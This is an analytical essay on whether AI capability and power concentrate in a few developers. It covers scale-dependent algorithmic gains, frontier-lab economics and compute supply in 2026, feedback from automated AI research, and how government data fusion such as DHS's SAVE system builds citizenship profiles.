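The researchers started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older ones one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains gave a combined improvement of 21.7 times over the older design, but testing the components together showed an improvement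 of only 7.9 times. The total was still below 100 times after the researchers included generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time.

The missing factor of several hundred could come from methods whose benefit depends on scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of increasing size using a modern Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), a Transformer with several components replaced by older versions, and an LSTM, the standard kind of network before Transformers appeared in 2017. The modern and older Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the newer components help a small developer about as much, proportionally, as a large one. The LSTM improved more slowly, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer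 to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The reason is a difference in exponents. Suppose that loss above its floor falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and as $C^{-\beta}$ with the new one. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed is then proportional to

$$C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, everyone saves the same proportion of compute. If β is larger than α, the proportion saved grows as compute increases. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the saving from replacing LSTMs with Transformers is a factor of about 352.

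The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 paper recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, but in 2022 another group found that training data should grow in the same proportion as the model. The two methods give nearly the same result for small models, so small developers lost little by using the wrong one. At 2023 compute budgets, however, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. Together, the two scale-dependent improvements make up 88 percent of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

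By contrast, the methods of a developer working with $10^{16}$ operations may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, which is less than hardware improved over ten years. That is a factor of roughly 1.3 a year, whereas *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes that everyone's methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year. The assumed rate is close to the one implied by the 22,000-fold estimate that this research was meant to explain, so the forecast that small developers will catch up may depend on a rate of progress that only large developers achieved.

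This result extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. Llama 2 70B has about 2,400 times as many. The result is also sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled with careful tuning, which hardly anyone has studied. Varying the difference in exponents by 25 percent left the two innovations with most of the explained gains, but their total still fell short of the original estimate by a factor of 6.5. Transformers are now available to everybody, so a small developer today falls further behind through this mechanism only if the next big improvement also works best at scale.

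Small developers would probably have trouble finding such an improvement, because it could look unremarkable or even harmful in a small-scale experiment. Only someone willing to risk a large training run would discover that it works. A small company that did find one would still need the compute to exploit it, and a larger rival that heard about the idea could apply it in data centres it already had.

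### Why the economics point to few firms

A company with many customers can more easily pay for compute on this scale. Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of a general-purpose model into three parts. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, and the compute alone for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Adapting the model to each use adds a smaller fixed cost, and running it costs relatively little per request. The company also benefits from economies of scope, meaning that serving several markets together is cheaper than serving them separately. The same model can plan a holiday, edit an advertisement and check a program for errors, so one training bill covers products for many industries.

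A simple formula shows what this means for the number of firms. If n equal firms share a market with annual revenue R, keep a fraction m of it after running costs, and each spend F a year to stay at the frontier, they break even when

$$n = \frac{mR}{F}$$

A market with $200 billion in revenue, half of it left after running costs, can support four firms that each have $25 billion in fixed spending. If fixed spending per firm quadruples while revenue only doubles, the market can support two.

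Vipra and Korinek concluded in the first version of *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly and that competition would be intense only among models behind the frontier. At the time, GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival.

The later version compares the market with the online platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies competed at a loss until the market tipped and one or a few survivors began to collect monopoly profits. Language models have similar economies of scale, and their customers are also reluctant to switch. Their network effects are much weaker, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. User data can improve a model and attract more users, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main source of quality. They add that an AI company, unlike the platforms, can use its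 best model to speed up work on the next one.

Their other concern is vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. A cloud company that also sells models could deny computing capacity to a rival developer, and a company that owns popular office software could put its own model in front of every user. Integration also has benefits. A company that makes its own chips doesn't pay another firm's profit margin on them, and no supplier can demand better terms after the company has designed its product around that supplier's chips.

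By late 2024, however, no monopoly had formed. Sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and all four leading companies had released or updated their best model within the previous three months. OpenAI had cut the price of generating text by 92 percent in under 20 months. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra wrote that there would be little reason to worry about concentration if competition stayed that intense.

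### The market in 2026

The OECD's count of developers shows that firms have since continued to enter behind the frontier, but there is less sign of entry at the top. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, the new owner of xAI, and named Google as a threat to Anthropic's lead. The same four developers held the top four places on the 2024 leaderboard, although Anthropic had been fourth. Several smaller competitors had by then dropped out. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai.

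The leaders can still lose ground quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47 percent in the third, to $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's difficulties mainly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's newest. If that is right, customers respond to small differences in quality, consistent with the argument about positional value, but that also makes it hard for any one company to stay dominant.

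Price competition has continued, but it no longer looks as severe as it did in 2024. Lower prices and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or about 5 percent of its second-quarter revenue. In the second quarter, the company had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, including training. If competition were forcing prices down to the cost of running the models, its revenue could not have been twice its compute spending.

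Anthropic's accounts give some idea of whether investment requirements or the market is growing faster. Its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Even the third quarter's slower revenue growth would multiply revenue by 4.7 if it lasted a year. So far, R has been rising faster than F at Anthropic. That doesn't show that the whole market can support more firms, because the company may have taken some of the revenue from competitors.

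Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can meet most of these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending.

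Buying compute on short contracts is expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and mainly blamed compute bought this way, which costs far more than compute under its multi-year deals. It would have made a profit without stock-based pay and one-off charges for employees' charitable donations. A newcomer faces the same choice between high short-term prices and a contract that lasts for years, but must make it before it has the customers to justify either.

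Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers have made no commitment comparable to its own and can leave at any time. If demand slowed, Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant companies absorb weaker ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be more likely than an independent developer to survive such a crash because they have other profitable businesses. The rivalry of 2026 could therefore still end in a shake-out, as it did for the platforms after several years of fierce competition.

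### Who owns the chips and the clouds

Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, all three have invested in the company, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that these suppliers could put their own compute needs first, or learn enough from its orders to improve their own strategies. It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. SpaceX therefore profits from Anthropic's growth while its subsidiary xAI tries to win Anthropic's customers.

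Two things limit the suppliers' leverage. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves its work between four kinds of chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The suppliers also need the business. Parekh (2026), in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI*, names Anthropic as SpaceX's biggest customer. But being able to switch suppliers helps less when compute is scarce, because the others may have already sold their capacity.

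Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence with a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the compute for its own use. It has already agreed to $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases. However, part of the money for its infrastructure still comes from large technology companies. In 2026, the chip company Broadcom may provide $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

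*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes how AI developers are turning into hyperscalers, companies that operate enormous data centres. American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5 percent of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the 2009–2024 average. If developers come to control their own data centres, cloud companies will have less power over those developers, but any new competitor will have to raise even more money.

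The world's total AI computing capacity has also grown quickly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Anthropic's spending has grown faster than that, and OpenAI's slightly slower. Dollars and computing power are different units, so this comparison is weak evidence about each company's share of capacity, but it gives no reason to think that the leading developers' shares are shrinking.

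The chips come from even fewer companies. By one estimate, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. Google's and Amazon's own designs have since given developers alternatives. But Akimitsu's concentration figures show that designers of advanced chips still depend on near-monopolies in packaging and in the machines that print the chips.

### Renting a frontier model

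Most organisations will never train a frontier model, but they can use one through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The customer usually pays by the token and never receives the model's parameters.

Companies that rent a model avoid the fixed cost of training one. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for GPT-4o to generate 100,000 tokens (roughly the length of a novel), although training such a model was very expensive. A two-person company could therefore use the same model as a bank. If access to a capability were all that mattered, the high cost of training would do little to concentrate power.

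The developer still decides the price, the permitted uses, how long it keeps customers' data, when it retires a model and who gets a new one first. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra note that this gave them an advantage over their competitors. They suggest that rules for public utilities might become relevant, such as the American law that forbids electricity companies from giving some customers undue preference. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) warns businesses about the danger of relying on a single supplier.

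How much power this gives a developer depends on the alternatives. A customer that dislikes one company's terms can move to another if the second model is about as good and the software needs little rewriting. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weak quarter, which suggests that some customers did object to its terms. Common API standards would make switching easier, while flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from paying for more than one service. A company that has built its product around one model's behaviour can take a long time to switch, even when a good substitute exists.

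Having more inference compute is still an advantage when firms rent access to the same model. A bank can afford to run far more copies of the model than a two-person company can, and the developer can reserve capacity for itself or keep some models for internal use.

### Whether several rivals are enough

Four strong competitors limit one another's power. Competition keeps prices down, gives customers alternatives, and means a company can lose business by holding back a useful invention. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the American telephone monopoly AT&T invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market for fear of harming its existing business. They came to light only after an antitrust settlement in 1956. A monopolist in AI could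 likewise hold back a better model, whereas a company with three close rivals would have to expect one of them to sell something similar. And if Forethought is right that exclusive access is the main danger, several companies with similar capabilities would make it harder for any of them to use AI against everyone else.

Corrigan is less confident that the existing rivals are sufficient. He argues that large technology companies can put pressure on others through their control of computing resources, data, access to models and distribution of products, which in effect lets them choose which newcomers succeed. He also warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few American developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. Competition between them might then reduce prices without adding much independence, since one flaw or shortage could affect them all.

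Rivalry can make some risks worse. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that companies in a concentrated industry might find it easier to take safety seriously, because competition pushes companies to release products early and spend less on safety research. Anthropic's filing seems to illustrate this pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company says it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and that it will lose to its competitors unless its AI helps build its successors.

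Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of power. A business that depends on an API needs a second supplier of similar quality, and for now it has several. A citizen worried about the political influence of AI companies gains less from competition, since rivals with the same interests can lobby for the same laws. Having several developers protects least against someone who controls the inputs they all need. Customers can switch models in an afternoon or a few months, but developers can't quickly replace their chips and data centres, so a government that can direct the supply of either has power over all of them.

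## Automated research

Unlike an ordinary customer, a developer whose language model can do AI research can use it to build a better model, which will then be better at research. Few capabilities help improve the model that has them. A company with an excellent translation program, for example, still needs people to improve it. Automated research also needs inference compute to run the AI researchers and experimental compute to test their ideas. If a lead in compute produces concentrated power in any area, it should do so in this one, because the developer with the most compute could find the best methods and use them to get more out of the same compute.

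*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the paper allows for an error of about a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more compute than today's models and that none of the compute would serve customers. But even 1 percent of the central estimate would be 200,000 researchers, while frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

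### The feedback loop

A larger workforce speeds up progress only if ideas don't become harder to find at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress accelerates even if nothing outside the self-improvement loop grows, including human staff and training compute. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding the remaining ideas could grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

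The main quantity in their model is algorithmic efficiency, A. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Three elasticities describe how an improvement in efficiency leads to further improvements:

- The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent.
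- The response of research to capability is the percentage by which effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable.
- The response of capability to efficiency is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent.

Progress accelerates if their product is greater than 1:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

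Each ε is an elasticity whose subscript lists the output first, then the input. R is research effort, which combines human staff, experimental compute and AI researchers. C is capability, and $\dot A$ is the speed at which efficiency improves. The fraction is the return to research. Its denominator reflects how past discoveries affect new ones. When $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last.

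Cunningham and colleagues then put numbers to the condition. Efficiency had been tripling every year and research inputs had grown at roughly the same rate, so the return to research is about 1. They measured capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The response of this measure to efficiency is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. One ECI point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

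Nobody has measured the gain per point. One rough estimate starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. The product is then 0.56, well short of 1.

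The comparison between 15 percent and 9 percent is fragile. The table shows how it changes with other plausible inputs.

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| Labour is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

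The second row uses an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for progress across all stages of training. It alone would put Anthropic above the threshold. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. If AI coding now accounts for a large part of research spending, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

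The fourfold productivity gain is also doubtful. It comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to a different model. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, such a gain would radically shorten forecasts if it were real. In METR's (2026) wider survey of technical workers, the median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

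Even an accurate figure would cover only the human part of research. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment. This is why the last row of the table matters: if labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling it raises the total by only about 60 percent. However, the 9 percent is an average over a period when AI went from barely useful to writing most of the code, so the latest point may have added more than the first. The paper suggests that the figure has been rising and doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

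Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI did all of the research. They use estimates from three subfields of AI that put the return to research labour between 1.2 and 1.9, where a value above 1 means that progress accelerates. At those values, with no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But two of the three 90 percent intervals include values below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from compute, especially if new methods help mainly at large scale.

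An acceleration could also stop early. If code runs a chip at half its maximum speed, for example, research can at most double the code's speed. And if AI improves one part of training while another stays the same, the unchanged part eventually determines the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. They also think AI could improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as optimising programs, while improving much less at the rest of the economy's work.

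### How a lead can widen without acceleration

Self-sustaining acceleration isn't necessary for a lead to grow. The following illustration isn't from Cunningham and colleagues, although it simplifies their model. Suppose that two developers start with the same efficiency and each improves it at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=R\,A^{E}$$

Here R is the research input that a developer pays for, and the larger developer has three times as much of it. E is the combined strength of all the feedback from efficiency to further improvement, including both the help from better AI and the growing difficulty of new ideas. Progress accelerates on its own if E is above 1. Below that, the solution is

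$$A^{1-E}=A_0^{1-E}+(1-E)Rt$$

As time passes, the starting value $A_0$ matters less, and the ratio of the larger developer's efficiency to the smaller one's approaches $3^{1/(1-E)}$. The table shows this ratio when the smaller developer's efficiency has improved by a given factor.

| E | Smaller developer improved 2× | 10× | 100× | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3 |
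| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 16 | 52 | 243 |

With no feedback, three times the input eventually gives three times the efficiency. With E at 0.8, still below the threshold, it eventually gives 243 times the efficiency. The lead takes a very long time to grow that large, and is still only 52-fold when the smaller developer has become a hundred times more efficient. But even a 16-fold lead is large. The same multiples apply if both developers' inputs grow, as long as one always has three times the other's.

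If inputs are constant, the smaller developer takes three times as long as the larger one to reach any given level, whatever the value of E. Feedback changes how much the larger developer can achieve during that delay, but it doesn't change the length of the delay.

The published calibration gives some idea of what the real value of E might be. Its return to research is 1, so the product of the three elasticities can replace E. If that product is 0.56, a threefold advantage in research input eventually becomes a 12-fold advantage in efficiency. With the lower estimate of 4 percent a point, the efficiency advantage is between four- and fivefold. A 12-fold advantage equals about 16 points on the ECI, the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Few customers would choose the older model at a similar price, and the difference could be decisive in a contest between hackers or military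 planners.

The illustration probably understates the leader's advantage because it holds the ratio of inputs at three, whereas a developer with a better model can earn more and buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in an extended version of their model, though they expect it to work more slowly. They also warn that a small difference in technical skill between developers could become a large difference in effective capability and power. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

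### Sharing, copying and the supply of experiments

The leader's advantage shrinks a great deal if its ideas spread, and when feedback is strong, this spread matters more than the original difference in budgets. Suppose half of each developer's discoveries reach the other and none overlap. The smaller developer then has an effective research input of 2.5 and the larger one 3.5, a ratio of 1.4. At E = 0.8, the eventual lead falls from 243-fold to about fivefold, and at E = 0.5 it falls from ninefold to twofold.

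Copying also limits the leader's advantage. If a follower can reproduce everything the leader does after a six-month delay, the lead can never exceed six months of the leader's progress. With efficiency tripling every year, that is a factor of 1.7. If automation made progress ten times as fast, it would be a factor of 243. A delay that is harmless now could therefore become dangerous, and followers would have to copy faster to keep the gap the same size.

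Companies know that such information is valuable. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside evaluators examine internal data but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Rivals can't copy methods they don't know about, though they may learn of some through leaks or discover them independently.

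Compute bottlenecks also limit the leader's advantage, although they may not help anyone else. If AI researchers produce ideas faster than a developer can test them, adding more researchers contributes little. Better AI then improves research less, and the lead returns towards the ratio of the two developers' experimental compute. In the illustration, E would fall towards zero and the eventual lead towards three. This would prevent runaway progress, but it would also prevent a small company with an excellent AI researcher from overtaking a company with more chips.

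Experiments take up a lot of compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Heavy use of experiments doesn't show that they are indispensable, since a developer may run many of them because compute costs less than the researchers' time needed to plan more carefully. It might run fewer if it had a million tireless researchers to plan them.

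*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether labour can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that time. If labs responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably interchangeable to some extent, whereas if the mix barely changed, labs probably need both. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. If σ is above 1, labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, compute becomes the bottleneck.

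The answer depended on the definition of the input. With research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, so labour could readily replace compute. With frontier experiments, meaning trial runs as large as the developer's latest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because each operation became much cheaper, but frontier models grew so much that a full-size experiment became more expensive, even compared with researchers' wages.

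The data aren't enough to determine which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figure implies a ratio closer to nine to one, though the two sources may have drawn the line between research and training differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

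The two definitions have different implications for concentration. If raw research compute is what matters, a developer with three times as much can run three times as many tests. But if only frontier-scale experiments are informative, a developer that triples its research compute and also trains models three times as large can run no more of them than before. It would have a bigger model than its rival but wouldn't necessarily discover new methods faster. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate to some extent from very small experiments, and that better AI might improve those extrapolations. Better extrapolation would weaken the bottleneck and, if the technique became public, would especially help developers that lack the compute for large tests.

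There is some direct evidence that experiments compete for scarce compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August 2026. In the following week, compute for reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed compute. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run.

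More inference compute doesn't always help. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's result is weak evidence about a varied research programme, because it comes from a single run on one narrow task. On that task, though, a company with a thousand times the inference budget would have gained almost nothing by spending it on the same agent.

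Some work may remain impossible for AI at any price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Making AI cheaper to run adds labour for the tasks it can already do, while making it more capable leaves fewer tasks to humans. If humans still have to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, and in sequence with the rest, research can become at most ten times faster. A developer with cheaper AI but the same human bottleneck would soon stop gaining on its rivals.

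### What companies have measured

According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by a human researcher. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. A well-funded university group could afford the median amount, but very few organisations could afford the higher amount for every researcher.

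These numbers measure activity more than progress. OpenAI also found that each of its researchers was running more experiments, but their compute had grown at the same time. Somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

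Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to them, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that the AI did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. None of the work measured was fully autonomous. Because Claude did the rating, the figure needs an independent check. Having Claude lead a quarter of the work could speed up research a lot or hardly at all, depending on what delays the rest.

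METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing the speed of AI progress, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, based on the company's version of the ECI. The 95 percent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but different methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the assessment.

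*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

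If METR is right, modest gains in labour may be enough to speed up progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research thought this estimate was far too high and guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. METR's finding fits Redwood's guess better, though neither estimate is well tested. A doubled pace doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without growing inputs, since Anthropic's spending on compute was still rising steeply.

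According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one of its Gemini 4 models to more compute and organisational investment. But by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling AI's help with building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

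Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its previous pace. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, while the later remark comes from an interview. The report also weakens the case for a simple link between compute and automated research. Google has an enormous supply of chips, but the clearest evidence of acceleration so far comes from Anthropic, which rents most of the chips it uses.

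Automating research may concentrate control within an AI company before it gives one company a lead over others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) warns that if developers need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to build dangerous capabilities, with few colleagues in a position to object. It recommends that companies track how they divide compute between uses and what share of their research budget goes to capital rather than staff. Governments could collect the same figures confidentially. Together, the figures would show whether research was coming to depend more on compute than on staff, though neither would directly measure the acceleration of research.

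### Renting research ability

The companies that build the strongest models have also used them for research in other fields before anyone else could. Google DeepMind used agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026). An unreleased Claude model found several results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer forms of encryption, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

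Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used a model that anyone could rent to find a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, a major result on a problem that had been open for decades. The algorithm finds the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to the network's size. The researchers credited the main ideas entirely to the model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument (Aaronson, November 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

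Three academics rented enough research ability to solve a famous problem without owning a data centre or working for the company that trained the model. This is evidence against the idea that only large developers can benefit from automated research. But one success doesn't show how often outsiders fail, or how many problems would need the unreleased models and larger teams of agents that developers can use. Expertise also mattered, because somebody without the academics' training could have rented the same model and been unable to tell whether the proof was right.

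Mathematics is unusually well suited to researchers who rent access to an AI model. Finding a proof takes inference compute but no laboratory, and a reader or a computer program can check the proof without repeating the search. Everyone can use a published proof. AI research often needs large experiments, and renting a model does not provide the chips to run them. Only someone with enough chips can find out whether an idea works at scale, and whoever finds an improvement has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

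Developers also decide when other people can start using a model. If a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it, its own staff can try the most valuable problems first. This head start matters little when many good problems remain and the solutions become public, but much more when only the first discovery has value, as with a patent or a profitable trading strategy. A rival AI developer is in the worst position, because it needs costly experiments as well as the model, and by the time it can rent the model, its competitor may already have used it to build the next one.

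## Joining government records for surveillance and targeting

Data fusion means linking records from separate sources so that someone can search and analyse them together. It needs much less compute than automated research, and its gains come mostly from adding records, sensors and connections between systems. A government with tax files, health records and satellite feeds might therefore have an advantage that a rival couldn't match by buying more chips.

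### How separate files become a profile

The U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a system for checking citizenship, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), that shows how data fusion works. An order from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how SAVE has operated since 2025.

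A state election office uploads to DHS the names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers of the voters it wants to check. DHS sends them to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its records and reports separately whether the number, the name and the birth date match. It then builds a profile showing whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead, and sometimes a place of birth and an immigration file number.

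DHS returns part of this to the election office, which can search the results one voter at a time or download them all at once. If SAVE can't confirm that a voter is a citizen, the office has to ask the voter for proof.

Before 2025, SAVE mainly searched DHS's immigration records, usually for one person at a time. It generally couldn't confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because DHS had no immigration file on them. Linking SAVE to just one more agency allowed it to do so for many of them.

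Much of the benefit comes from having a common key, here the Social Security number. Without a key, an analyst linking 50 files might have to work out how to match 1,225 pairs of files, instead of attaching each of the 50 files to the key once. The key only has to be built once, and each further file then takes little work to add. SAVE also helps DHS complete its own copy of the key. When an election office submits part of a number and Social Security finds a match, Social Security gives DHS all nine digits to keep.

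### Why pairings overstate the gain

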